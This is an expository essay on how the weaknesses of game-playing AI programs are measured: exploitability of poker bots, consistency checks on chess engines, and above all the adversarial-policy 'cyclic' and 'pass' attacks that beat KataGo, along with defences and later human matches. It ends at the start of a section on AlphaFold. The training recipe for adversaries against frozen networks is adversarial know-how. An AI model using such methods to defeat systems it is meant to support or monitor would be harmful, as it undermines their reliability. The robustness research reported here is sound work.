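No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their remaining chips, and the version used in computer competitions has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The leading programs solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, then adapted the solution to the full game. For years, researchers could compare these programs only by having them play each other.

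Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a cheap way to show that a program was exploitable. Their method, local best response, starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, the method multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would act that way with it. It then chooses its own action by assuming that, unless the program folds at once, neither player will bet again. On that assumption, the value of calling a bet is

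value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

where w is the chance of having the better hand at the end. If the pot holds 10 big blinds, calling costs 5 and w is 40%, calling is worth 4 − 3 = 1 big blind. Folding is worth zero, so the method would call unless a raise promised more.

Despite looking only one action ahead, this method won more than 3.18 big blinds a hand from every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested, including the second- and third-placed programs from 2016. A perfect opponent would win at least as much, which is over four times the 0.75 big blinds a hand that a player would lose by always folding.

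Competition results had not shown this. The top three programs of 2016 were less than 0.024 big blinds a hand apart. Slumbot, which placed second, had beaten third-placed Act1 but lost more to local best response than Act1 did. Human opponents could not have copied this method exactly, because it requires the program's complete strategy, including what the program would do with each possible hand.

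However, a failed attack does not show that a program is safe. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every combination of cards but whose strategy covered only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all the player's remaining chips. When they restricted local best response to the same bets, it lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, although a full calculation showed that a perfect opponent under that restriction would win 0.09. When they let local best response choose among 56 bet sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds a hand, so most of the program's weakness lay in situations its strategy did not cover.

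### Libratus against the professionals

Over 20 days in January 2017, four leading professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand.

In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Brown explains that at the end of each day the professionals received a record of every hand Libratus had held, whereas poker players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. They lost despite this extra information, which makes the result stronger evidence than an ordinary match would be.

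Libratus also improved during the match. Each night, a supercomputer worked out better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used and that the original strategy had covered only roughly. This addressed the kind of weakness that Lisý and Bowling had found in other programs. Because the match tested Libratus together with its nightly repairs, it is weaker evidence of how a fixed copy would do against someone who could study it for months. The winning margin also does not measure Libratus's exploitability.

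Libratus often bet far more than the pot contained, which strong players had associated with bad play. Brown took the experts' long hesitation over these bets as a sign that the program was playing well. The hesitation is weak evidence by itself, because an unfamiliar bad bet could also make an expert hesitate. The match result is better evidence, and Brown says large bets later became much more popular in high-stakes poker.

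### Checking a program without the answer

For most chess positions there is no tablebase to consult. Fluri and colleagues instead looked for contradictions in Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four rules:

- If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change its value.
- Swapping the two sides' positions and the player to move should not change the value for that player.
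- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the value.
- Playing the best move should not change the value either.

In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate. A position is worth as much as its best move, so the two estimates could not both be right.

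The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. Suppose Leela rates a position at 0.6 and its mirror image at −0.1. Both positions have the same true value, but the ratings differ by 0.7, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.35 or more.

The researchers tested each rule on 200,000 or 400,000 positions, with 400 visits per evaluation. The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's evaluations differed by more than each amount.

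| Check | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, and eight times as much search made them three to seven times rarer. Fluri and colleagues found them more often with a program that repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest contradictions. In its first run, with 1,600 visits per evaluation, 0.09% of the positions it examined had a difference above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random positions.

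Greater playing strength did not guarantee greater consistency. The researchers tested two versions of Stockfish, one with the neural evaluation and one with the older hand-written formula. When they gave the older version about 50 times as much search to make the two equally strong, it contradicted itself less often than the neural version. With equal search, the older version was weaker and no more consistent, so the extra search probably explains most of the difference.

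A program can pass all four checks and still be useless. If it rated every chess position as exactly even, its ratings would never contradict each other, but they wouldn't show which side was winning.

Improving a model's results on one check doesn't always improve them on another. Fluri and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4 to forecast events, and checked whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. Telling it to consider both questions together reduced serious violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between its forecasts for differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

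## KataGo, 2022 and 2023: an attack that beats a superhuman Go program

Go has too many positions for anyone to calculate KataGo's exploitability, but an opponent that regularly beat KataGo would show that the program is highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent in 2022, although it lost to amateurs.

### Why people considered KataGo superhuman

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and amateurs and professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly, starting with ELF OpenGo, another program built on AlphaZero's method, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of games against the best human player, which puts it about 400 Elo points above the top human rating of 3,845. They then used games between programs to compare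 KataGo with ELF OpenGo.

By this estimate, KataGo without search plays like a weak professional. It overtakes the best humans at about 128 visits a move and is rated about 4,500 at 512 visits. Twenty straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, but KataGo's estimated lead over people is so large that this hardly matters. A more serious weakness is that the chain, like any prediction from Elo ratings, treats strength as a single quantity.

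### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Researchers knew that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the attack from the research organisation FAR AI, notes that some people expected such weaknesses to disappear as AI systems became more capable. KataGo was a good test of that idea because it played far above human level and had learned by self-play.

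Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a player designed only to beat one particular program. They froze KataGo, so it did not learn while the adversary trained. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary began with a small, untrained network and played all its games against KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It lost nearly every game at first, but it could still learn something about Go from those losses because it was also trained to predict details such as which player would own each point.

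The researchers also changed how the adversary searched for moves. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's moves because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns and sampled each reply from that network's probabilities. If the network gave a blunder a 30% probability, about 30% of the search at that point followed the blunder, so lines that exploited it scored well.

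This prediction left out KataGo's own search. The researchers tried a more accurate version that ran the search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplied the computation needed by the number of visits KataGo used.

The adversary would have learned little from losing to a much stronger opponent, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo without search. Once it won more than half its games, they replaced that version with a later one. After it had caught up with the strongest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move, requiring a 75% win rate before most of the increases.

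Training the final adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, at most about 14% of the 15,900 or more that KataGo took. A copy saved partway through, after 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### The pass attack and the scoring objection

The first adversary Wang and colleagues trained used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner, let KataGo surround most of the board, and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead on points.

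The result depended on the scoring rules. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which many Go programs use, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The adversary's corner therefore counted, but the empty points in KataGo's much larger area counted for nobody because they touched the adversary's scattered stones.

Critics objected that this was a quirk of computer scoring. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo the win. Some also suspected that KataGo passed because of settings that made it follow human conventions. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched those settings off, and that KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others.

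KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it was using. But the mistake mattered little to people who used KataGo with search, because the pass adversary could no longer beat it at 32 visits a move.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which was otherwise almost as strong as the original. But the patch created a new weakness, because in some standoffs whoever moves first loses stones, and the patched program couldn't pass to avoid moving first. One adversary learned to set up these standoffs, though it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

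### How the cyclic attack works

Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched program. This adversary learned what they call the cyclic attack, in which KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, and more of the adversary's stones surround the ring. The adversary wins by capturing the ring.

In one game the researchers describe, KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits a move. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary started a small group that a good player would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it mostly played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

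Starting at move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the black stones that formed a closed loop around its small group. The researchers suspect that KataGo's strength in the centre helped the attack, because a player who is strong in an area can usually ignore the opponent's moves there safely.

KataGo could have saved the ring and the game until the adversary's move 189. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the rescue, but KataGo missed it.

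In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring, so a person watching it would get no warning in time to prevent the capture.

The adversary doesn't always complete the attack. The researchers studied ten games it lost, and in every one it had created a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In six of them KataGo broke out, often with moves that would have been natural even if it had not detected the danger. In the other four the adversary could have captured the ring but played the wrong move.

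### More search helps, but not enough

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all the matches below. The patched version is the one that could not pass early.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
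| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

The test covered only 50 games, so the attack's true win rate against KataGo at 10 million visits could plausibly be between 58% and 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because a search that large takes KataGo more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The results are usually lopsided because the adversary gives up most of the board to set up one huge capture, and loses badly if the capture fails. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows ten games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by more than 150. The attack needs space and worked only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

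Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needed to find a winning move in ten games it had lost to an earlier adversary at 1,600 visits a move. They started from the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten.

But adversaries trained against KataGo with more search set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture against the earlier adversary, and 8.4 moves before it in games that the final adversary won against KataGo at 10 million visits.

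The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move and gave it a billion visits on the last move where it could still have won. It played a losing move in all five. More search makes the attack harder, but no practical amount would have made KataGo safe.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary had never played Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict their moves. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that Wang and colleagues considered superhuman. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat those programs, and the adversary plays like a beginner.

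Other Go programs share the mistake. Wu wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, that the problem with rings first came to light in about 2020 or 2021. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo at the time, and found that they misjudged the same positions. Wang and colleagues later discovered that an opponent could create such positions in almost every game.

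Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the American Go Association. Without computer help during play, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. Pelrine also won six of nine further games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

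Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, then the strongest available on the Go server KGS. In the one loss, Pelrine captured the ring but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would beat virtually any opponent. Mezha.Media quotes Pelrine as saying the trick is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Other people later used it to beat the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

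Pelrine was a strong player, and someone without basic Go skills would struggle to surround the ring while keeping enough of the rest of the board. But the method is a general plan that a person can adapt to different games, unlike a memorised sequence of moves.

Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the earlier pass adversary by more than 250. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, where it ranked as a beginner. In all its games against humans, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, which may have weakened it. The researchers doubt that predicting human moves better would have helped much, because the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

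Elo ratings cannot describe these results. Under the formula, a player who wins 97.3% of games against a program rated at least 4,500 should have a rating above 5,100, far higher than any human's. The adversary's actual rank on KGS was about 17 kyu, a novice's grade.

### Why KataGo misjudged the ring

One explanation is that KataGo had seen too few rings in training. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack, Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Wu started some of KataGo's self-play games from such positions, and within two months its evaluations of many of them had changed dramatically. That supports the explanation, although Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, found that new cyclic attacks could beat the retrained program. Rarity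 alone also doesn't explain why KataGo misjudged rings so badly, since it handles many other unfamiliar positions well.

Wu gave Go Magic another explanation, which is that the network relies on rules of thumb that fail for loops, such as the diagonal-point rule for false eyes. An opponent normally destroys a false eye by cutting off the stones on one side of it. In a loop, those stones are still connected around the other side, so two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and people also find it confusing at first.

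A network that relied on this rule would judge a living loop to be dead. In the cyclic attack, KataGo makes the opposite mistake and judges a doomed loop to be safe, so the rule alone cannot explain the attack.

Wu's explanation for that mistake is that KataGo may count a ring-shaped group's liberties, the empty points next to it, more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points. It could count the liberties of a long group by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. The total stops when it reaches the end of a group, but in a ring it can keep going round and add the same liberties again. After three trips, a ring with four liberties would appear to have 12, enough that a group is rarely in danger.

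A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Such a method is harder to learn, and it would hardly have improved the network's results because so few rings appeared in training. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

Experiments with edited positions support the idea that the loop itself causes the mistake. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing one or two stones, without affecting the best move or which groups were alive, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Wu ran similar tests and found no problem when KataGo's stones surrounded a group without linking back to each other.

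Wang and colleagues also found that breaking the ring most clearly affected two or three of the 256 channels in one late layer of the network. A channel is a set of activations covering the whole board. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on ring positions.

None of this shows that the network counts liberties the way Wu described. RobertJasiek objected in the forum that Wu's account was guesswork about a black box, and Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" KataGo also receives liberty counts from ordinary code as part of its input, so a literal miscount may not be the whole explanation.

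If the weakness comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that connects distant points directly should do better. Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional network with one that also had transformer layers, which let every point use information from every other point. On 24 of the cyclic adversary's games, the transformer layers reduced the measured probability of an attack from 70% to 24%.

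Architecture therefore seems to matter, but changing it does not make a program safe. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported in 2024 that Adam Gleave's team had built a Go program with a transformer network and that a new adversary beat it in 78% of games.

Other researchers blame self-play, because two players with the same blind spot rarely exploit it. Wang and colleagues cite an attack by Timbers and colleagues that won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits, so KataGo is not the only self-taught program with an exploitable weakness. But the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested was also vulnerable, and it had learned from a million human games, so a program can evidently acquire this blind spot without self-play.

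These explanations are compatible. The architecture may make loops hard to judge, while self-play produces too few of them to correct the error.

### Should anyone still call KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it consistently. A commenter objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that another program had found with a lot of computing power. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won their games. A player can't memorise the computer's whole analysis and has to learn an idea well enough to use it in new positions.

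That reply is convincing about who deserves credit for Pelrine's wins, but whether KataGo is superhuman is a separate question, and the researchers' wording on it has changed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of the study by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported beating KataGo at "near-superhuman" strength. The later version included results at much higher search settings and had "Superhuman" in its title. By 2024, Gleave preferred "typically superhuman", Scientific American reported. Wu told the magazine that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

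Strong Go programs still beat professionals who play normally. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an interview in *go lives* (2026) that FineArt wins about 90% of its fast online games against professionals, even though it gives them a two-stone handicap. He called KataGo "100% superhuman".

Both sides can accept that KataGo beats professionals who play normally and that the 2022 version lost to people who knew the attack. "Superhuman on average" is a fair summary, but the average depends on the opponents. Suppose the 2022 version won 99% of its games against ordinary professionals and, like the bot that Pelrine played, one in 15 against people who used the attack. Its overall win rate would drop below 50% once slightly more than half of its opponents used the attack.

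## KataGo since the attack: defences and the 2026 handicap match

David Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022. It was reasonable to expect a fix, because even novices can learn to stop the attack after a short explanation, an attacker can only play legal moves, and a Go program need not play worse in ordinary games to resist attacks.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's defence and two of their own. They wanted a program that didn't make losing blunders a person would avoid, took a lot of computing power to attack, and could overcome any remaining weakness by searching more. They trained new attackers against each finished defence, as a real opponent could. The table shows how often the new attackers won.

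| Defended program | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | new attacker | 512 | 81% |
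| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

### Training on hand-made positions

Wu wrote out positions based on the original adversary's strategy and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those too, eventually raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

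The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended KataGo, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% as much computing as the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variation on the old one.

More training on ring positions did not remove the weakness. An attacker had won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The December 2023 network had more than twice as much training on these positions, but a new attacker won 65% of games against it at the same number of visits.

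Search helped the defended network more than it had helped the original. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the study, reports that the same attacker won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The original KataGo had lost 72% of its games even with 10 million visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December network is already superhuman at 64 visits, yet it still lost more than a quarter of its games with about a thousand times as many.

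In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new attackers' games. Tseng and colleagues responded with an attacker that built a larger, elongated ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The rise from 27% to 56% doesn't prove that the added positions made KataGo worse, because the two figures come from different attackers.

The gift attack doesn't use a ring. To encourage new ideas, Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early copy of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring strategy. The attacker steers the game into a position where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

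KataGo had trained under the rule against repetition, and ordinary code marks the forbidden moves in its network's input. The gift would have gained nothing even if the recapture had been legal. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. Its win rate fell faster than the ring attackers' as KataGo searched more, so it is less of a threat to someone who uses a lot of search. But it shows that KataGo had at least one serious weakness that practice with rings would not have fixed.

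### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people finding and writing out the positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They took the undefended KataGo and trained it against the original adversary until its results stopped improving. Then they trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its ordinary skill.

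At 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained with. It also beat the earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries played a very poor strategy by normal standards.

After the last round, the researchers trained the adversary once more, for longer than before. Its training used 26% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

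They also trained an attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions. Using less than 5% of KataGo's computing, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, and it too had learned to attack a ring. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training stopped helping. Another new attacker also failed when KataGo searched extensively. The nine rounds therefore did protect KataGo against attackers trained with little computing, provided that it had time to search.

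The rings in these attacks differed in size, location and the shape of the small group inside. A person who can stop one version can stop the others with little extra effort, but KataGo's training on some versions did not carry over reliably to the next.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, but over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as the defence. They suggest finding ways to generate varied attacks with less computing, or training methods that let a program learn more from each example. They also suggest updating a program while its opponents are still learning to exploit it, much as Libratus's developers did each night during the poker match.

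### Replacing the convolutional network

To test Wu's idea that convolutional layers cause the mistake, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead. They trained it on self-play games, using the equivalent of 563 days on one graphics processor. It needed far more search than KataGo to play well, but at 32,768 visits they judged it about as good as the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals.

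An attacker trained against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged ring positions on boards as small as 11×11.

These results show that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, but the type of network may still make a difference. The mixed network that Ju and colleagues tested was less vulnerable than a purely convolutional one, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might solve the problem.

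They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but it can't be the only one, because Ju and colleagues found a weakness in a network trained on human games.

### Wu's assessment and the new networks

Go Magic published its interview with Wu on 23 March 2026, as an edited version of a podcast. The podcast may have been recorded much earlier, because the interviewer describes the research on the attack as "a year or two" old. That would date the recording to between late 2023 and 2025.

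Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network handle such positions reliably. Adding examples by hand mostly works, but there are too many special cases to cover.

Wu gave the example of capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first. The outcome depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, the size of their eyes, and whether three or four groups are involved instead of two. If a race depended on just six such features, with five possibilities for each, there would be 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds of race, before considering the size and shape of a ring. A person can often grasp the main idea from a few examples, but Wu thinks a network needs examples of most of the combinations.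 The few it still gets wrong would hardly matter in ordinary games, but an attacker is trained to find them.

KataGo itself may soon rely on transformers. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, added experimental support for training them, but the playing engine could not run the resulting networks until a major release that summer. A transformer network might well make KataGo stronger in ordinary games, but given the results with the vision transformer, that would not be evidence that it can withstand ring attacks. Testing this would require training attackers against the new networks.

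### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, so he placed two black stones before KataGo, playing White, made its first move. KataGo also received only half a point for moving second, instead of the usual seven or so. Nate Morse, the Go teacher, told Lantz that this put Shin about 18 points ahead at the start.

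The organisers gave Shin this advantage to make the contest roughly equal, because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains. He also had much more time, with five hours a game followed by 30 seconds a move, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns.

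KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*. The bulletin carries a notice that an AI model generated its text, so this is less certain than the time limits. If the hardware details are right, KataGo ran on cards made for home computers rather than on a supercomputer.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves | Share of an 18.5-point lead that Shin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
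| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 | all of it |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | nearly 300 | 14 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 points |

Shin resigned game 1, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). KataGo had played an unusual move on its second turn, and Morse recalled Shin saying afterwards that he took the move as a sign that KataGo would choose moves to exploit him instead of the best moves. Shin therefore played too cautiously, fell behind where he needed to be, and then started a fight in the centre that he lost. Kasparov had also drawn conclusions about Deep Blue's intentions from a few surprising moves.

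For game 2 Shin chose a long, complicated corner sequence that he had memorised. It filled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked in the opening, but KataGo attacked strongly in the middle game, and Shin told reporters that at one point he thought he was losing. He had to fight after all, and won after almost five hours.

In Game 3, the players mostly competed for territory, with no fierce fighting in the middle, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin kept well over half of his starting lead. He received 250 million won, including his playing fee, and a car.

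The same report gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of game 3. Such figures normally come from an engine and assume two equally strong players, so this one was not a forecast for Shin against KataGo. He had lost game 1 with the same handicap.

### Why avoiding fights helped

Shin made about 110 moves in game 3. With an 18.5-point lead, he could lose an average of 0.17 points a move and still win, and he lost about 0.06. In an even game, he would have had almost no margin for such losses. By filling the board quickly and keeping the position simple, he faced fewer difficult decisions in which he could lose many points at once.

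Shin's problem in fights may have been judgement rather than calculation. Morse thought Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but could not match its judgement of the positions at the end of each line. Fights require many such judgements. A player might see, for example, that one line leaves him ahead by about seven points and another by about nine, without being sure which is which.

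KataGo's settings also favoured a quiet game. Its handicap mode, trained on games between a copy with a lot of search and a copy with less, chooses aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer wrongly. Morse understood that the organisers had turned such features down for the match. Without them, KataGo tends to play as if its opponent will find the right reply, so it gives little value to moves that set traps.

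That fits Shin's explanation. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that AI is "too perfect" and won't gamble even when it is behind. He also said that simply copying KataGo's moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses. The best move for KataGo may lead to a position that only KataGo can handle.

### What the match measured

The match gave a rough measure of KataGo's lead over the best human player. At these settings, two stones and a large time advantage were enough to make the games competitive. Shin won two of the three games, which is compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from 9% to 99%, so three games are too few to tell whether the handicap was slightly too large or too small.

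FineArt's record against professionals suggests that two stones are often too few for a professional to win. Its opponents had about a 10% chance in each game, and a player with those odds would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time. Shin probably had a better chance because he is stronger than most professionals and had hours to think. KataGo's restricted settings may also have helped him.

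Morse did not believe that an even game without compensation for White would be close, while noting that game 3 could make it look that way because the handicap was worth only seven points more than Shin's winning margin. A player who is ahead can choose safe moves that give up a few points, and Shin could not have played that way without his lead. Shin said it was "impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point".

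PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out the handicap. In an online discussion where CobraCommander quoted an article's sentence about the two stones, another reader wrote that the headline had suggested even games. 천 (2026) did mention the two stones in the headline, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

PC Gamer also called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, overlooking Pelrine's earlier wins with the ring attack, which needed no handicap.

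The sponsors plan to hold a match every year. Morse expects that next time KataGo may be allowed to think during Shin's turns and use its handicap mode, with the handicap still at two stones. That would give a better estimate of how far ahead a full-strength program is.

Shin won the match by protecting territory, so it did not test whether the current KataGo can withstand a ring attack. The size of a program's lead in normal play is a poor guide to whether it can withstand one. In 2023 Pelrine, an amateur, beat a KataGo-based bot after giving it nine extra stones, whereas in 2026 Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo.

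## AlphaFold at CASP: predictions tested blind against experiment

Researchers can check a predicted protein structure against a laboratory measurement, which they can't do with a move in Go.

Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue, and a typical protein has a few hundred. Researchers can easily read the order of the residues, called the sequence, from an organism's genes. The chain folds up in the cell, and its three-dimensional shape largely determines what the protein does. The prediction task is to work out the shape from the sequence.

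A specialist can reject a predicted structure, or model, if its atoms overlap or its bonds have impossible lengths. But a wrong shape can obey the same physical rules as the right one. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that in August 2020 the biologist Nick Grishin was assessing predictions from groups he knew only by number. He remarked that group 427, which was DeepMind with AlphaFold 2, had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. He could not tell which from the models alone.

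AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related sequences from other organisms, because residues that tend to change together are probably in contact in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known structures uses these patterns to predict the positions of the atoms, without simulating the folding. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) considered about 30 sufficiently different related sequences enough for a good prediction.

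### How CASP works

In the early 1990s, several methods for predicting protein structure seemed to be improving rapidly but did poorly in practice. Lupas and colleagues say that some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", in which researchers predicted structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to prevent this.

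For each round, laboratories tell the CASP organisers about structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not published. The organisers release only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit up to five models of each target, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing which group made which model. CASP (2026) does not allow assessors to compete in the parts of the contest they judge.

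The main measure is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. An assessor's software lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each residue is from its correct position. It calculates the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages the results.

Suppose a tiny protein has five residues, and the model misplaces them by 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 3 and 10 Å. Two of the five are within 1 Å, three are within 2 Å, and four are within both 4 and 8 Å. The score is

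GDT = (40 + 60 + 80 + 80) / 4 = 65

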